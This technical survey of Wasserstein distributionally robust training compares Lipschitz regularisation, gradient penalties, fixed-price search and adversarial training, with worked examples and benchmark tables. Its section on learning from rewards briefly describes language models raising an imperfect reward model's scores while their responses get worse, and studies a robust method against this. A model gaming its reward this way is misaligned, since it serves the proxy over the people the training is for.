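Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, proposed this penalty as a general way to regularise non-convex models. They applied it to Wasserstein generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial data and another scores how real the data look. Computing the penalty takes one gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs. Training then differentiates the length of that gradient with respect to the parameters, so an update typically takes two to three times as long as an ordinary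 one.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* gives the size of the error from approximating worst-case risk with a gradient penalty. For smooth losses and small radii $r$, the error shrinks like $r^2$ when the Wasserstein order $p$ is at least 2, but only like $r^p$ when $p$ is between 1 and 2. An example with $p = 1.5$ shows that the slower rate is unavoidable. When all the data are at 0 and the loss is $z^{1.5}$ for $z \ge 0$, the slope at the data is 0, so the penalty is 0, but the worst-case risk is $r^{1.5}$. At a radius of 0.01, this is 0.001, ten times $r^2$.

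If the loss has kinks, training points close to them add to the gradient penalty's error. Take the loss $\min(10z, 1)$ with data spread evenly from 0 to 1, order $\infty$ and radius 0.02. The loss has slope 10 at a tenth of the points and is flat at the rest, so the gradient penalty is 0.02. For points between 0.08 and 0.1, the loss reaches its maximum of 1 before they have moved the full distance, so the true worst-case rise in average loss is 0.018.

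The same paper covers networks with one hidden layer of leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. At order 2, with $d$ inputs, $h$ hidden units and $n$ data points, its error bound is $r\sqrt{dh/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 784 pixels, 100 hidden units and 60,000 images, the bound is about $1.14r$. The penalty is about $r$ if the slopes are near 1, so the theorem does not guarantee that the formula is accurate for a network of this size.

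For a convex loss, the gradient formula never exceeds the worst-case risk, because a convex function lies on or above its tangents. For other losses, it can be too high, as it was near the ceiling, or far too low. The penalty is zero if the loss is flat at the data, even if it is steep a short distance away, so a small penalty in training does not guarantee any upper bound on the worst-case risk.

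It can still be more useful than the Lipschitz surrogate, as the newsvendor problem shows. Suppose each unsold unit costs 1, each unit of unmet demand costs 3, and past demand is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The average cost is lowest with a stock of 75. The Lipschitz constant is 3 whatever the stock, so the surrogate recommends 75 at every radius. At order 2, the gradient penalty derived in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* is

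$$r\sqrt{1^2 \cdot F + 3^2 \cdot (1 - F)},$$

where $F$ is the share of past demand below the stock level. More stock lowers the penalty because fewer days have the steep cost of unmet demand. With a radius of 5, the recommended stock rises to 78.

### Searching at a fixed price

With squared Euclidean distance and a fixed price of transport $\lambda$, the objective of Sinha and colleagues is

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sup_z \big[\ell(\theta; z) - \lambda\|z - z_i\|_2^2\big].$$

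Each update has three steps:

1. Draw a training point $z_i$.
2. Starting from $z_i$, climb the expression in brackets by gradient ascent to a point $\hat z$. The experiments used 15 steps.
3. Change the parameters by a gradient step on the loss at $\hat z$, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; \hat z)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.

In the last step, we can treat $\hat z$ as fixed, even though it depends on $\theta$, because a small shift in $\hat z$ at a maximum does not change the penalised loss to first order.

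Gradient ascent finds the true maximum if the expression in brackets is concave in $z$. Let $M$ be the Lipschitz constant of $\nabla \ell$ in the data. The loss curves upwards at a rate of at most $M$, and the penalty curves downwards at a rate of $2\lambda$, so the expression is concave for any $\lambda$ above $M/2$. Under this condition, Sinha and colleagues prove that training approaches a stationary point of the objective at the usual rate for stochastic gradient methods, up to an error that depends on how accurately gradient ascent finds each maximum.

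The Lipschitz constant of the loss itself, $K$, limits how far the points move. At the maximum, the slope of the loss equals the marginal penalty, which is $2\lambda$ times the distance moved, so no point moves further than $K/(2\lambda)$. With $\lambda$ above $M/2$, every move is shorter than $K/M$. For logistic regression with fixed labels and weights of Euclidean length $w$, $K = w$ and $M = w^2/4$, so the limit is $4/w$. A model with $w = 20$ can train with this guarantee only against moves shorter than 0.2. Where the loss is nearly flat around the training data, the points move much less than this limit.

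The method is also directly linked to the Lipschitz surrogate. A move of length $t$ gains at most $Kt - \lambda t^2$, which is never more than $K^2/(4\lambda)$. Replacing each search with this limit gives the bound $\hat R(\theta) + \lambda r^2 + K^2/(4\lambda)$, and its minimum over $\lambda$ is $\hat R(\theta) + rK$. Searching gives a tighter bound because it uses the actual gain available around each point.

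After training, the root mean square distance the points move gives a radius $\hat r$. If the searches found the true maxima, the average loss at the moved points equals the worst-case risk at order 2 and radius $\hat r$. For any other radius $r$, $\lambda r^2$ plus the average penalised loss is an upper bound on the worst-case risk.

The logistic example with one training point, a score of 2 and $\|\theta\|_2 = 1$ shows how the estimates compare. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the point moves by 0.134 and its loss rises from 0.127 to 0.144, which is the exact worst-case risk at a radius of 0.134. The next table uses order 2 and a radius of 0.5.

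| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Gradient penalty objective | 0.187 |
| Adversarial risk | 0.201 |
| Worst-case risk | 0.201 |
| Fixed-price bound, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.260 |
| Fixed-price bound, $\lambda = 0.182$ (best price) | 0.201 |
| Lipschitz surrogate | 0.627 |

The surrogate is exact here at order 1, so 0.627 is not too high for a user who wants protection against rare large moves.

The certificate needs an extra term for sampling error to cover new data, and this term shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ with sample size $n$. Sinha and colleagues warn that the term may be too large for security-critical uses, and they omit it from their plots of the certificate. Without it, the certificate still bounds the worst-case risk around any given set of test points.

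ReLU networks have no finite $M$, so Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth activation functions. Even then, they checked the concavity condition only at the data. At their main setting for MNIST, it held for 98% of the training images. When they halved the penalty on perturbations to protect against larger changes, it failed for more than 10%. Where the condition fails, gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum, and the calculated value may then be below the worst-case risk. In the extreme case, the loss is flat around the training point and rises sharply farther away, so gradient ascent never leaves that point.

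### Adversarial training

Adversarial training limits the distance directly. In the usual version, the attack starts at a random point within $r$ of a training image, takes several steps in the direction that raises the loss, and returns to the edge of the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. The parameters then take an ordinary gradient step on the attacked image. The attack may miss the worst image in the region, so its average loss is at most the adversarial risk. This gives

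$$\text{loss under attack} \;\le\; R^{\mathrm{adv}}_r(\theta) \;\le\; R_r(\theta) \;\le\; \hat R(\theta) + r\,\mathrm{Lip}(\theta).$$

The fixed-price bound is also at least the worst-case risk. It can be above or below the Lipschitz surrogate, depending on the price.

For small radii and smooth losses, adversarial training nearly coincides with the order-$\infty$ gradient penalty, which is $r$ times the mean slope at the data. At larger radii, adversarial training's search can also find a steep rise in the loss within distance $r$ that can't be detected from the slope at the training point. The search must first cross any flat region in between, which a random start makes more likely but does not guarantee.

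Underestimating the risk also changes which model training prefers. Let $A(\theta)$ be any underestimate, let $a(\theta) = R_r(\theta) - A(\theta)$ be its shortfall, and let $\theta_A$ be the model with the lowest $A$. Since $A(\theta_A) \le A(\theta^*)$ for the robust optimum $\theta^*$,

$$0 \le R_r(\theta_A) - R_r(\theta^*) \le a(\theta_A) - a(\theta^*).$$

The chosen model's shortfall is therefore at least as large as the robust optimum's. Unlike training on an upper bound, which favours models for which the bound is tight, training on an underestimate favours models whose weaknesses the search misses. A low loss under the attack used in training is weak evidence of robustness, so evaluation needs a different, stronger attack.

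Sinha and colleagues compared their method on MNIST with adversarial training that used a single large step, several small steps, or several steps with projection back into the permitted region. They set the radius for each to match how far their own method moved the images. All the networks classified at least 99% of unaltered test images correctly. Under moderate attacks, the network trained with their own method made the fewest errors, whether the attack limited the Euclidean length of the change or the change to each pixel. Under large attacks, the networks adversarially trained against per-pixel changes made fewer errors than theirs. The comparison did not include a Lipschitz regulariser.

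### Robust overfitting

Both adversarial training and training over a Wasserstein ball can overfit. Accuracy under attack keeps improving on the training images, but on test images it peaks and then falls. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, measured this over 200 epochs on CIFAR-10. The fall began shortly after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100.

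Their Wasserstein method adjusts the penalty on distance during training. The penalty rises if the attacked images have moved further than the radius on average, and falls otherwise. This lets the user control the radius again. But the images and networks do not meet the concavity condition, so the method gives no certificate.

Liu and colleagues attribute the overfitting to sampling error, which a small Wasserstein ball does not cover. Their remedy lets the opponent move the data and then change the weights of the moved points, up to a Kullback-Leibler divergence of $\gamma$. In practice, each update perturbs a batch of images adversarially and then gives more weight to those with the highest loss. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. Reweighted adversarial training is an earlier method that adds a similar reweighting to ordinary adversarial training.

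| Training method | Accuracy without attack | Best accuracy under attack | Final accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 84.8% | 52.9% | 45.2% |
| Wasserstein | 83.9% | 53.2% | 46.6% |
| Reweighted adversarial | 84.0% | 51.2% | 47.3% |
| Wasserstein with reweighting | 83.3% | 52.0% | 48.6% |

Replacing separate budgets with a shared one made little difference to the overfitting. The Wasserstein network dropped 6.6 points from its peak, compared with 7.8 for adversarial training, and reweighting reduced the drop to 3.4. On CIFAR-100, reweighting helped less, reducing the drop from 7.3 points to 5.9.

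However, stopping ordinary adversarial training at its peak works better than reweighting and training to the end. Its peak was 52.9%, above both the final and the best result of the combined method. The peaks were chosen using test accuracy, so stopping based on separate validation data would probably give slightly lower figures. Reweighting also lowers accuracy without an attack, to 80.4% at $\gamma = 0.2$, twice the value in the table.

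The theory behind the remedy guarantees that, with high probability, the training objective is an upper bound on the loss under attack on new data, provided that $\gamma n$ exceeds a logarithmic factor times the number of small balls needed to cover the data space. Liu and colleagues argue that the number of balls is manageable because CIFAR-10 images vary in only about 26 independent ways. But even two balls per dimension would make it $2^{26}$, or 67 million, while $\gamma n$ is 5,000 for 50,000 images and $\gamma = 0.1$. The guarantee therefore does not apply to the networks in the table, and the case for the method depends on the measured accuracy.

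Liu and colleagues did not test a Lipschitz regulariser, so their results do not show whether it would overfit less than adversarial training.

### The four methods side by side

| | Lipschitz regulariser | Gradient penalty | Fixed price | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of error | too high, given a valid constant | too low for convex losses, either way for others | too high if the search finds the maximum | too low |
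| Extra cost per step | a few multiplications per layer with layer products | a second backward pass through the input gradient | about 15 gradient steps on the data, 5 to 10 times the training time | usually about 10 gradient steps on the data |
| Required of the loss | a finite Lipschitz constant | smooth around most training points, with limited growth | a Lipschitz gradient and a high enough price | gradients that lead the search to high losses |
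| Typical failure | a heavy penalty that makes the model too cautious | a cliff beyond a flat region | a false certificate when the price is too low | weaknesses that the attack misses, and robust overfitting |

A gradient penalty applies only at Wasserstein orders above 1, where a ball of a given radius is smaller than at order 1. Part of its apparent advantage over a Lipschitz penalty with the same radius may therefore come from protecting against fewer distributions.

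### Where the Lipschitz regulariser is the better choice

Lipschitz regularisation works best for linear and kernel models trained on small samples. For a linear model with the hinge, logistic or absolute loss, the surrogate is exact at order 1 and the training problem is convex, so a standard solver finds the robust optimum without searching over data. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues used it to train support vector machines on ten small data sets, and Cranko and colleagues used it for kernel machines.

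One detail can make the penalty useless in regression. If both features and labels can move, and the distance is the sum of the two movements, Gao and colleagues show that the penalty for the absolute loss is

$$r \max(\|\theta\|_*,\, 1).$$

When the dual norm of the weights is below 1, the regulariser equals the constant $r$ and has no effect on the fitted model. For example, with Euclidean distances between features, weights of $(0.3, 0.4)$ have a norm of 0.5, so the regulariser would not shrink them. A modeller who wants protection against errors in the features alone should hold the labels fixed.

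Lipschitz regularisation is also useful when a model must certify each prediction quickly, since a network with a known Lipschitz constant needs only one forward pass. The fixed-penalty method needs a search of about 15 gradient steps for each test point, and it bounds the average loss over a ball rather than guaranteeing that prediction. Adversarial training gives no certificate by itself. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* uses a Lipschitz network to certify the class of every pixel in an image, where a separate search for each pixel would take far longer.

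In decision problems with convex losses, the regulariser helps if the decision changes the Lipschitz constant. It does not in the newsvendor problem, but it does in portfolio choice, an application that Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn consider. If a portfolio puts a share $w_j$ of the money in asset $j$ and the loss is minus its return, the loss is linear in the asset returns, with constant $\|w\|_2$ under Euclidean distance. The penalty is $r$ if all the money is in one of four assets and $r/2$ if it is divided equally, so the regulariser favours diversification. Because a linear loss has the same slope everywhere, the gradient penalty and the adversarial risk give the same objective, and there is no reason to use a slower method.

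Gao and colleagues use the linear case to explain models of consumer choice, such as the multinomial logit. These models can describe a buyer who maximises average utility plus a term that favours spreading choices over several products. The same behaviour follows if the buyer instead guards against errors in the estimated utilities.

### Learning from rewards

A Lipschitz penalty can also be exact and still lead to poor decisions, as an experiment with language models illustrates. Developers often train such models on a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to score responses. Because its scores are imperfect, training can keep raising them after the quality of the responses has begun to fall. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, place a Wasserstein ball around the rewards.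 For one prompt, let $v_i$ be the score of response $i$ and $w_i$ the probability that the language model produces it. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the scores, the worst-case objective is to maximise

$$\sum_i w_i v_i - r \max_i w_i.$$

The average reward is linear in the scores, with Lipschitz constant $\max_i w_i$. The penalty has no slack, but it depends only on how concentrated the probabilities are, not on which response has the highest score.

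Wang and colleagues instead minimise the worst-case regret, where regret is how far the average reward falls short of the best achievable under the same changed scores. With scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 and a radius of 2, the Lipschitz penalty gives each response a probability of one third, while minimising regret gives them 58%, 33% and 8%. Wang and colleagues prove that if the scores rank the responses correctly, the regret solution has at least as high a true reward as the solution that maximises worst-case reward.

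The experiments compared nine methods on a language model with half a billion parameters. A separate, stronger reward model, never used for training, stood in for human judgement. The table shows the highest average improvement in that reward model's score that each of four methods reached.

| Method | Highest improvement |
|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 |
| GRPO, a standard training algorithm | 1.27 |
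| PPO, another standard algorithm | 1.20 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 |

The worst-case reward method came last of the nine. A loose Lipschitz bound cannot be the cause, but the choice of radius may have contributed. The method used the same budget as the regret version. With a radius of zero, its penalty would vanish, leaving ordinary training, so a smaller radius might have brought it closer to GRPO.

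Derman and Mannor (2020), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a similar bound for an agent that chooses actions over time. Here each data point is an estimate of how the environment responds to actions. The value of a policy is its expected total reward, where each further step into the future multiplies the reward by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. They show that the worst-case value is at least the average value over the estimates minus

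$$r\,\frac{\beta\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and $\beta$ is a constant. This penalty is the same for every policy, so subtracting it cannot change which policy is best. It can also be too large to certify anything. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\beta = R_{\max} = 1$ and a radius of 0.02, it is 198, while no policy has a value above 100. The theorem allows a smaller constant that depends on the policy but gives no formula for it.

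The fixed-penalty method has had more practical success in this setting. Sinha and colleagues trained an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart, shifting each simulated next state towards a lower reward, with a fixed penalty weight on the size of the shift. Both this agent and an ordinary one balanced the original pole for almost the full 400 steps. When the pole was twice as heavy, the robust agent lasted 334 steps on average and the ordinary one 150. With stronger gravity, the averages were 398 and 190.

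### Where another method is better

For large networks judged by accuracy under attack, adversarial training is usually the better choice. Networks with a capped constant are much less accurate on ImageNet, and they certify only small changes. Liu and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks against larger changes, and at the best point in training the networks still classified about half of the test images correctly. That figure is an estimate, and a stronger attack could lower it. At the end of adversarial training, accuracy was 45.2% under a 10-step attack and 41.6% under AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. An application that needs a proof has to accept the smaller certified radius.

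A gradient penalty is a reasonable compromise if the expected changes to the inputs are small, the loss is smooth and nobody needs a certificate. An easy check is to run a search-based attack on the trained model and see whether the loss rises much faster than the gradients at the data points predict. If it does, adversarial training is worth the extra time.

None of the four methods is well suited to changes in subgroup shares, but the reweighting that Liu and colleagues add does cover them. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the opponent can raise a group's share of the data from 10% to about 28% without moving any points.
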